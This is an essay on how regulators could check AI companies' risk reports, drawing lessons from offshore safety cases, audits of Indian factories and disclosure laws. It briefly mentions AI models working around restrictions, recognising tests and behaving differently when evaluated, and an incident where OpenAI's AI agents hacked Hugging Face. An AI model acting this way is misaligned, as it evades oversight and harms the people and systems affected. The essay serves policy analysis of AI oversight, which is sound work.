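Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on that North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that such inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

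Cullen's report of 1990 recommended requiring operators to show that they had found the major hazards on their platforms and brought them under control. Under regulations from 1992, an operator had to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and could not run the platform until the regulator accepted the safety case. For a gas explosion, the operator might have to explain how large a leak could be, how quickly the crew would detect it, and how long people could survive in a shelter while they waited to escape. Inspectors could then visit the platform and check whether the shelter matched its description.

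Since Piper Alpha, British waters have had no platform disaster on that scale. Safety cases may be part of the reason, but Britain made other changes at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each one helped. For example, it required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines and took responsibility for safety away from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

The Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, shows how a safety case can fail. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger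 of having fuel pipes close to very hot air ducts.

According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the ministry's adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports properly, and the aircraft was still dangerous.

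Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages such mistakes. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports this and overlook evidence against it. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause an accident. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

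Defenders reply that every approval depends on an argument, even if nobody writes it down. An official who approves an aircraft because it meets a list of rules is assuming that the rules cover every important danger, which was false for the 737 MAX. A written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), the computer scientist John Rushby recommends that reviewers actively search for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them much shorter, involve the people who operate the system more in writing them, and rename them "risk cases".

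In the earlier example, a company might argue that its virus filter is safe because ten biologists failed to get past the repaired version. A reviewer looking for defeaters would ask whether the biologists tried other languages, whether they had two weeks or two afternoons, and whether any of them had broken such a filter before. Leveson's engineers would ask much the same questions, so the two sides are closer than they first seem. They disagree mainly about whether people who have written an argument for safety can still look hard for its flaws.

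Leveson seems right that the people who write a company's safety case often can't challenge it themselves. Adding an outside reviewer isn't always enough, because the Nimrod safety case had one and still failed. Rushby's reply to Leveson therefore depends on reviewers who have the time, skill and incentive to prove the company wrong. A regulator that can't provide such reviewers will probably get little more from a safety case than a better-organised risk report.

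### How much of this applies to AI?

The incentive that affected the banks applies to AI companies too. A company that reports a lower risk can sell its model now, when it might otherwise have to delay the release or pay for stronger safeguards. AI companies have at least as much discretion as the banks had. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how it counted cheating, a much larger difference than the 22% to 29% in the German data. The banking studies suggest that risk reports will be least reliable when a company is losing money or falling behind a rival, though nobody has tested this for AI.

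Finding no sign of lying is weak evidence that a company's risk estimates are accurate. The German banks' estimates became too low without any obvious adjustment of individual numbers. Something similar could happen at an AI company if staff checked test results for errors only when the results were alarming.

The 737 MAX case is most relevant to new models that a company presents as small improvements on old ones. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is an example. There is no evidence that the comparison is wrong, but a reviewer who examines only the differences that the company mentions could miss an important one, as the FAA did with MCAS.

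The greatest difference between banking and AI is the amount of data. A bank supervisor can compare the bank's estimate with its losses on about 250 trading days a year, while an AI regulator hopes never to see a catastrophe. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 10%. There is still a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five years will pass without one. By then the company may have replaced the model many times, so the record would be little evidence about the current one.

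Regulators could get more data by counting smaller failures. Before releasing a model, a company could predict how often its monitors will catch the model working around a restriction, or how many of 1,000 new attacks will get past the virus filter. The regulator could then compare the prediction with the result, as bank supervisors do with trading losses. This would show whether the company tends to be too optimistic about things that happen often. It would be weaker evidence about catastrophes, which may have different causes. The regulator would also have to make sure the company didn't improve its record by looking less hard for failures.

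Aircraft regulators also have better tests than AI evaluators. Once someone asks what MCAS will do if its sensor fails, engineers can feed it false readings in a simulator and measure how pilots respond, and they broadly agree on how to run such a test. AI evaluators have no agreed test for whether a model could help someone develop a new weapon, and a model, unlike MCAS, may recognise the tests they do have and behave differently.

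Regulators' powers also differ. The Health and Safety Executive could keep a platform closed until it accepted the operator's safety case, and the FAA could keep an aircraft on the ground. Neither the European Code nor the three American states' laws make an AI company wait for approval before releasing a model.

Finally, the German study depended on two estimates of the same risk, only one of which affected how much capital a bank needed. An AI regulator could get a second estimate for the most important claims in a risk report. For example, outside biologists with no stake in the release could estimate how much the model would help someone make a weapon. They would have the same test results and access to the model as the company, but wouldn't see its estimate. If the company's estimates were usually lower than theirs, the regulator would have evidence of bias long before any catastrophe.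 The biologists could be wrong too, especially if they know the model less well, so the regulator would still have to find out why the estimates differed.

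## Can independent auditors do the checking?

Outside auditors could give regulators a second estimate of the risks in a company's report and save governments from hiring dozens of specialists. But an AI company usually chooses its own auditor and decides what the auditor may see, so the auditor has reasons to please the company. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

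### What does an AI auditor do?

People use "audit" for at least three jobs. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its safety framework promised. An evidence review checks whether the company's tests support its conclusions. In fresh testing, outsiders run their own tests on the model or its safeguards.

| Job | Question about the virus filter | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did ten biologists attack the filter for two weeks, as the framework promised? | The full framework, internal records and interviews with staff |
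| Evidence review | Do the biologists' results justify calling the filter robust? | The unredacted risk report, the logs and the result of each attempt |
| Fresh testing | Can new attackers get past the filter that customers use today? | The live filter, a version of the model without safeguards, computing power and several weeks |

The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 is mainly a compliance audit, so the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the tests were good enough. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI auditing by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Illinois auditor's report must include any material departure from the law and the reasons for it, a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The auditor must also describe its methods and the information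 it reviewed, so officials should be able to see whether it studied test logs or only interviewed managers.

Anthropic described something closer to an evidence review in a June 2026 proposal for federal law, which the committee quotes. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review covering how rigorous the report's reasoning was, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim, especially about the level of risk.

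Evaluators have had to correct misunderstandings about their role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. METR did the work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to publish its findings.

### What happened when factories couldn't choose their auditors?

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in its air and wastewater, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the protections were strong. The Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no auditing firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row.

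Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether the auditors told the truth and whether different incentives would make them more honest. With the Board's help, they studied 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four parts:

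- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover proper measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these factories themselves, so they had no customers to lose.
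- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of those factories too, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, the audits were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust from factory boilers), while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

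The auditors probably never took some of these measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still reported 39% of their particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

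The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the Board saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Those penalties included cutting off a factory's utilities, which the Board had done to about one factory in ten in the year before the study.

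### Which part of the change worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every factory in the new system got all of them. But the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones, because some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. There is also some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

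Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If the Board had only raised the fee, auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. Repeating the readings would have done little if factories could still choose their auditors, because a lenient auditor would have kept winning customers. An auditor assigned at random would still have skipped some of the work if the fee didn't cover it.

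For AI, central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Companies could pay into a fund, which would pay auditors a fixed fee. Random assignment would be harder because there are so few auditors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing much the same work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom says that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Far fewer could judge whether a model helps someone grow a virus, so there might be only two or three auditors to choose from for that job.

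The repeated readings would be the hardest part to copy. Two chemists with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. But if two teams attack a virus filter and only one gets through, the other may have been less skilled rather than dishonest. Repeating the tests would still expose auditors who never ran them, and such auditors seem to have been a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

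Random repeat checks are also less likely to catch an auditor who does only a few audits. If a college has a 20% chance of repeating each reading, and an auditor invents ten readings, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that the college will repeat at least one of them. If an AI auditor does four reviews a year and goes easy on all of them, a regulator with a 20% chance of repeating each review has a 41% chance of repeating none of them. The regulator would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests within every review.

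Factories in both groups knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, but the colleges came unannounced. An AI company that knows which accounts belong to testers could likewise apply a stricter filter to those accounts, so a regulator should run some of its repeat tests from ordinary customer accounts.

### How do evaluators depend on the companies they check?

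Many AI evaluators need access from companies most, unlike an auditor in Gujarat, who wanted the next fee. METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies, although it gets free use of their models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR has disclosed that its free use of products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs an Assembly committee, says other evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026).

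One review shows how this pressure works. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They reviewed an incident rather than a risk report, but the work was similar because they had to judge a company's account of its own models from evidence the company supplied.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the reviewers had planned to spend two days on site. After they noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, the investigation grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If the reviewers had kept to their original plan, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

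OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. The reviewers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings and say that they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check that claim without seeing the original.

The reviewers also acknowledged worrying that if this review went badly for OpenAI, other developers might not invite outsiders after the next serious incident. That worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The pressure required no threat from OpenAI, and because METR took no payment for the work, a central fund like Gujarat's wouldn't have removed it. A legal right to investigate serious incidents probably would have removed most of it.

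Companies also control how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio did disclose all this, so readers know to treat its results with caution. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often have to share a single connection to a model and soon reach its usage limit. This prevents them from running large tests in the time they have.

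Evaluators also have personal ties to the companies. METR works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and it disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close relationships with employees of AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a threat to humanity. These critics suspect that evaluators with those views may be too ready to find danger.

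Experts with no ties would be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. Banning every connection could leave nobody competent to do the work. It seems more practical to ban financial interests in the company and require evaluators to disclose any other ties.

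### Who would control the auditors?

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 provides for standards they can apply. The June 2026 version of SB 813 gives the state until 1 July 2027 to set up a commission, which will write two kinds of standard. Auditors will use the minimum standard to check whether an AI system complies with state law, and the advanced standard to check whether it is substantially safer than the law requires. Auditors capable of applying the advanced standard can become independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as qualified to assess AI safety. The commission will also write procedures for removing auditors from the register, for example if they have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings.

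SB 813 doesn't make AI companies hire these auditors. A group of experts appointed by Newsom was due to recommend in November 2026 whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

It makes some sense to set up the profession before making audits compulsory. Business groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed procedures or rules of professional conduct. That was a reasonable objection to compulsory audits in 2025, but it will be much weaker once the commission publishes its standards.

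In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill that would go further, requiring large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. The organisation would check compliance, as in Illinois, but also whether the company's framework was adequate. It would have access to unredacted documents, staff and records. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, also relies on such organisations.

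Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. These evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, which could be enough to do an evidence review and run new tests on the model.

The arrangement also has conflicts of interest. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly, and another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent and that it wants pooled or government funding in the long run. METR and other nonprofits have discussed using their own funds to test parts of the arrangement at Anthropic.

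It isn't yet clear how freely embedded evaluators will be able to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, although Anthropic seemed to have changed its position with some evaluators by 8 October.

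Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

Companies need some protection, since an evaluator who moves between two rivals could carry secrets from one to the other. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on one company and less able to compare how different companies handle the same problem.

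Embedded evaluators will need employees to speak openly to them. Around the time of these negotiations, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could be allowed to see any document and still not know which ones to ask for.

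The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal most like the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse, funded by voluntary fees from AI companies, would accredit auditors and assign each audit to one of them. Companies couldn't choose a lenient auditor, and auditors who published unfavorable findings would have less reason to fear losing future work.

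The table compares who would control the auditor under each arrangement. I have marked the inferences with "presumably".

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who can dismiss the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Factory, under the state's audit rules | Not the factory |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Company | Company | Company, which the law obliges to provide what the audit needs | Company, presumably, by hiring another the next year |
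| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company, presumably | Company, presumably | Company, by contract | Company, presumably; the state can also remove the auditor from its register |
| Embedded evaluators | Company | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits plan to pay for themselves | Company | Company, presumably |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | Company, presumably | Clearinghouse, presumably, by withdrawing accreditation |

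The main weakness of the clearinghouse is that companies can choose whether to pay for it, so a company with something serious to hide could stay out. The clearinghouse would also be under government oversight, so a president who wanted to protect a company could pressure the people who accredit and assign the auditors. This weakens the Federation of American Scientists' argument that private auditors will matter more because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

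### Can auditors replace experts in government?

Private auditors can pay higher salaries than governments, which helps them hire experts. Officials would still need enough expertise themselves to set the standards, judge the auditors and act on their findings.

An auditor can't decide whether a virus filter is good enough without a standard, and companies benefit from a lenient one. California is giving the job of writing standards to its commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to write them for everything from health care to cybersecurity. The Chamber is probably right, but its objection is a reason to give the commission specialist staff and working groups, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested. In the June version, two of the seven members represent businesses that develop or deploy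 AI, so the others will need technical advice that doesn't come from industry.

Officials also have to find out which auditors do honest, competent work. In Gujarat, they relied on engineering colleges that could repeat the auditors' measurements. A regulator would need people who can repeat tests on AI models, but far fewer than if it did all the testing itself.

By the earlier rough estimate, fully checking every report would take the EU's AI Office 1,440 reviewer-weeks a year, and it has 880. If auditors did the full checks and the office repeated a fifth of each, that would take 1,440 × 0.2 = 288 reviewer-weeks. Reading all the reports would add 96, for a total of 384, or 44% of the time available. On these assumptions, good auditors would let the office cover every report with the number of staff it has, but those staff would still have to include biologists and people who can attack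 a filter.

Finally, someone has to act on the results. Before the experiment, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board considered the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. More accurate reports helped because the Board could understand a pollution reading and punish the factory. In Illinois, the Attorney General will have to decide from a redacted audit whether a company's departure from its framework was trivial or dangerous. The Attorney General will then have to go to court to seek a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation. A company might well decide that paying the fine costs less than repairing its filter, unless customers or investors react to the public summary of the audit.

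## When does a duty to disclose change what companies do?

People who read a company's public documents might persuade it to repair its virus filter even if a $1 million fine doesn't. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a commentary critical of SB 53, traces the law to an old theory that once the facts are public, markets and concern for reputation will discipline companies without much direct action by the state. Legislators have relied on the same theory in laws on company accounts, factory pollution and drinking water, and economists have studied some of those laws closely enough to show when it works.

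### How can a published fact make a company safer?

Suppose the company in the earlier example publishes that four of its ten biologists got past the filter. Publishing the result doesn't improve the filter. Disclosure leads to a repair only if somebody reacts in a way that gives the company a reason to make one, or if its own managers learn something from the exercise.

| Who reacts | What they do | What they need |
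|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy a safer product or pay less | A report they understand, a risk they care about and another product to buy |
| Investors | Sell shares or charge more for capital | News they didn't already have, about a danger that threatens profits |
| Courts | Order damages or penalties | Somebody with the right to sue and evidence of what the company knew |
| Legislators and officials | Write stricter rules or enforce existing ones | Staff who read the reports, and political support |
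| Employees | Object, resign or report what the company left out | Knowledge of the facts and protection against dismissal |
| Rivals | Copy a good safeguard or expose a bad one | Technical detail and something to gain |
| Managers | Fix problems they find while preparing the report | A measurement that is new to them, and a budget |

SB 53 makes some of these reactions harder. Stanford Law School points out that injured people cannot sue under the act. A victim could still try to use a company's safety report as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

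Unlike everyone else in the table, managers can act even if nobody outside the company reads the report. A company has to count the attacks that get past its filter before it can publish the number, and the people counting may find a problem that nobody had noticed.

### Why would a company reveal bad news?

A company with a weak filter would rather keep quiet about it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, keeping quiet doesn't help. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this "unravelling" result and later research on it.

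Imagine four companies whose filters block 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of attacks. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the four figures but not which company has which, and they will pay more for a better filter. If no company discloses its figure, customers expect each filter to block the average, 60%. The company with the best filter therefore gains by proving its figure. Customers then expect only 50% from the other three, which gives the company at 70% a reason to disclose too.

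| Filters of the silent companies | What customers expect of them | Who gains by proving its figure |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% | 60% | The company at 90% |
| 70%, 50%, 30% | 50% | The company at 70% |
| 50%, 30% | 40% | The company at 50% |
| 30% | 30% | Nobody |

Only the worst company might stay silent, and customers can work out its figure anyway. If this always happened, governments would never need to require disclosure.

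If customers can't check the figures, the company at 30% can claim 90% as easily as the company that achieved it. Customers who realise this will ignore all the claims and again expect 60% from everyone, so the best company gets no reward for its filter and has less reason to pay for a good one. Customers who don't realise it will trust the weakest filter as much as the strongest. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes the theory as being about sellers who give buyers *verifiable* information, but readers of an AI company's system card can verify very little of its contents.

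A penalty for lying can partly replace proof that a company's report is true. But if a company has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, California's maximum fine of $1 million costs it an average of only $100,000 per violation. Damage to its reputation might deter it more, though that also depends on someone discovering the lie.

Even with perfect verification, unravelling stops early if some companies have never tested their filters. Imagine eight companies, two at each level, where only one of each pair has run a test. The four untested companies have no results to publish, so they stay silent, and their filters block 60% of attacks on average. The tested companies at 50% and 30% can stay silent too, because customers can't tell them from the untested ones. Customers would expect any silent company's filter to block about 53% of attacks, the average for all six, so the tested company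 at 50% would look worse if it published.

A duty to publish test results would expose both of those companies, but it could also discourage testing, as with reports on internal use. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it must disclose everything it finds. A duty to publish therefore works better alongside a duty to run particular tests. SB 53 largely lets companies choose which tests to run.

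Readers also have to be suspicious enough when information is withheld, and many aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The first players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the second players weren't suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. An official who reads AI risk reports gets little such feedback about rare catastrophes.

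### Did factories pollute less once they had to report it?

In 1986 Congress required American manufacturers to tell the public each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The requirement, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, was a last-minute addition to a law on chemical emergencies. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest. Publishing figures seemed weak compared with legal limits backed by penalties.

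Factories with at least ten full-time employees had to report if they made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of listed chemicals, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. They reported each chemical on a standard form, executives had to sign off on the totals, and the EPA put everything in a public database. Most of the releases were legal, and the reporting requirement did not limit them.

The first totals were far higher than expected. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air each year, and by his account industry denounced the figure as "environmental paranoia". The companies' reports added up to 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times as much. Graham and Miller think the reported figures helped bring about the stricter air pollution law that Congress passed in 1990.

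Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. Supporters of disclosure usually cite this figure, but actual releases may have fallen by less, and disclosure may not have caused that decline.

Companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and they could choose the method. They could also reclassify waste. A factory might report an activity as recycling one year, then count it as part of production the next year and no longer have to report it. Graham and Miller cite a study of waste reported between 1991 and 1994 that attributed half of the reductions to "paper changes" like these. Such changes could also increase the reported figures. When the paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

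Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large drops that companies reported. Reporters at ProPublica once found what looked like a pollution scandal in the inventory, then learned that a Fortune 500 company had submitted wrong numbers. The data may have improved over time, at least for some chemicals. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, looked for statistical anomalies in factories' reports on lead and found evidence that the reports had become more accurate, although they call this result a puzzle.

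Researchers can't test whether the law caused the drop in toxic releases by comparing the years before and after it, because nobody tracked releases before. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, turned to the records of oil refineries instead. She found that refineries had become substantially cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. But their toxic releases fell most where they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which other laws already limited, and where those limits were strictest. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have been a by-product of conventional regulation. Bui thought the inventory's supporters had overestimated the effect of disclosure and underestimated that of conventional regulation.

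Bui also questioned whether investors had forced companies to clean up. Earlier researchers had found that heavy polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published the data. But the EPA published every company's data on the same day, so anything else that moved an industry's shares that day would have affected many companies at once. Treating the companies as independent cases therefore exaggerates the evidence. When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. Investors in other industries may have reacted, since *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) reports that market responses vary by industry.

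Bui thinks the most likely explanation is that state and local governments used the data to regulate more strictly. Refineries in states with specific targets for reducing toxic releases were much cleaner than refineries elsewhere. If she is right, the inventory worked mainly by showing officials where to act, and they needed the power to do so.

The choice of measure also affected what companies did. They reported chemical releases in pounds, with no adjustment for how poisonous each chemical was or how many people it reached. Journalists and campaigners used the totals to list the top polluters, and executives wanted to be off the list by the following year. A company could get off the list by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one that was just as toxic, or by cutting a fairly harmless one that it released in large amounts. Not all companies did this, and reported releases of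 known or suspected carcinogens fell faster than the total in the late 1990s. But the law gave companies no particular reason to start with the most dangerous chemicals.

### Did reports to customers make drinking water safer?

Researchers got a better test when Congress changed the law on drinking water in 1996. American suppliers already had to keep contaminants below legal limits and report violations to their state. The change also required them to give customers a yearly report listing contaminants and any violations, starting with a report on 1998. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household. Smaller ones only had to publish it locally or provide it on request.

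Bennear and Olmstead's study *The impacts of the "right to know"*, which they summarise in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, covers 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before 1998, the large suppliers broke the rules about once every two years on average. Judging by the difference between large and small suppliers, the duty to mail reports reduced the large suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

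Bennear and Olmstead thought the most likely reason was political pressure, because suppliers feared angry residents. Lost sales were a less likely reason, since customers could hardly switch to another supplier, and buying bottled water to drink would barely reduce a supplier's sales. The reports also didn't seem to tell managers anything new, since they had been reporting the same violations to the state for years.

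A larger study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), pointed to a different explanation. It used data on 46,900 suppliers nationwide from 1990 to 2001. The researchers matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones that only had to provide it on request, and compared how violations changed in each group. The duty to publish reduced health violations by about 33%. The absolute reduction was small, roughly one fewer violation a year for every 26 suppliers, because most suppliers had none. The effect lasted through all four years the researchers could observe.

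Mailing the reports had no consistent effect beyond that of publishing them. Suppliers also responded similarly regardless of how wealthy their customers were or which party those customers voted for. If angry residents were the cause, the effect would probably have been bigger where the reports reached every home or where people cared more about pollution. Baker and colleagues therefore think it more likely that managers improved their methods. Managers already knew about the violations, but having to explain them to the public each year may have made managers work out how to prevent them.

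This explanation is plausible, but nobody observed the managers learning. Baker and colleagues inferred it partly from the lack of differences between communities. They didn't know exactly whom each supplier served, so they had to use county averages, which could have hidden real differences. The 33% figure is also uncertain, because they could no longer detect an effect when they left out suppliers serving more than 10,000 people and controlled for size in more detail. The larger suppliers may therefore account for much of the effect.

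Some violations may also have disappeared from the records because suppliers avoided detecting them. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that suppliers had taken water samples strategically to avoid recording a violation. Baker and colleagues couldn't check for this nationally because that required reading paper records for every supplier. They did test whether suppliers were adding more disinfectant to kill bacteria and thereby creating carcinogenic by-products. They found no sign of this, but violations involving by-products were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to detect.

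Even with these doubts, the drinking-water studies are better evidence for disclosure than the fall in reported toxic releases. But the law they examined had advantages that most disclosure laws lack. Suppliers had to meet a legal limit and test their water for specified contaminants, and the state could penalise them if they failed. Bennear and Olmstead conclude that disclosure complemented these rules and did not replace them.

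### When do readers make a difference?

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared many disclosure laws in *Full Disclosure* (2007) to find out why some work better than others. In the cycle they describe, readers have to use the information in decisions they already make, and companies have to notice that those decisions have changed and find it worthwhile to improve.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the clearest success of disclosure laws. Los Angeles required restaurants to display a letter grade where customers could see it on their way in. Diners can easily understand a C, see it while choosing where to eat, and go to another restaurant. The owner notices the empty tables and knows how to get a better grade. A disclosure law is likely to fail if readers don't value the information, can't understand it, get it too late or have no alternative. It can also fail if companies don't notice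 how readers react, or would lose more by improving than by ignoring the reaction.

Fung, Graham and Weil add that a law must improve over time or it will decay, because companies learn how to comply without changing anything. They expected the drinking-water reports to lose their effect, since suppliers gained little from them and few citizens' groups were pressing for better ones. Baker and colleagues found no such decline over four years, though that is a short time. If managers were learning from reporting, the law may have worked without completing the cycle. The Transparency Policy Project notes that the reports improved little over the years in scope, quality or use.

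Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject most mandated disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that people don't read the forms that lenders, doctors and websites must give them, don't understand the ones they read, and can't use what they understand. They think simpler forms won't help much, because the decisions are complicated and people face hundreds of other forms. Legislators still pass such laws because they cost the government little and offend hardly anyone.

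Their argument is mainly against disclosure to ordinary people who face an unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a mortgage. It is much weaker against reports written for specialists, who read many of them and know what to look for. The political part of the argument still applies to AI, because a legislature can pass a disclosure law to avoid a harder decision. Stanford Law School's commentary makes this criticism of SB 53.

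### Who reads AI risk reports?

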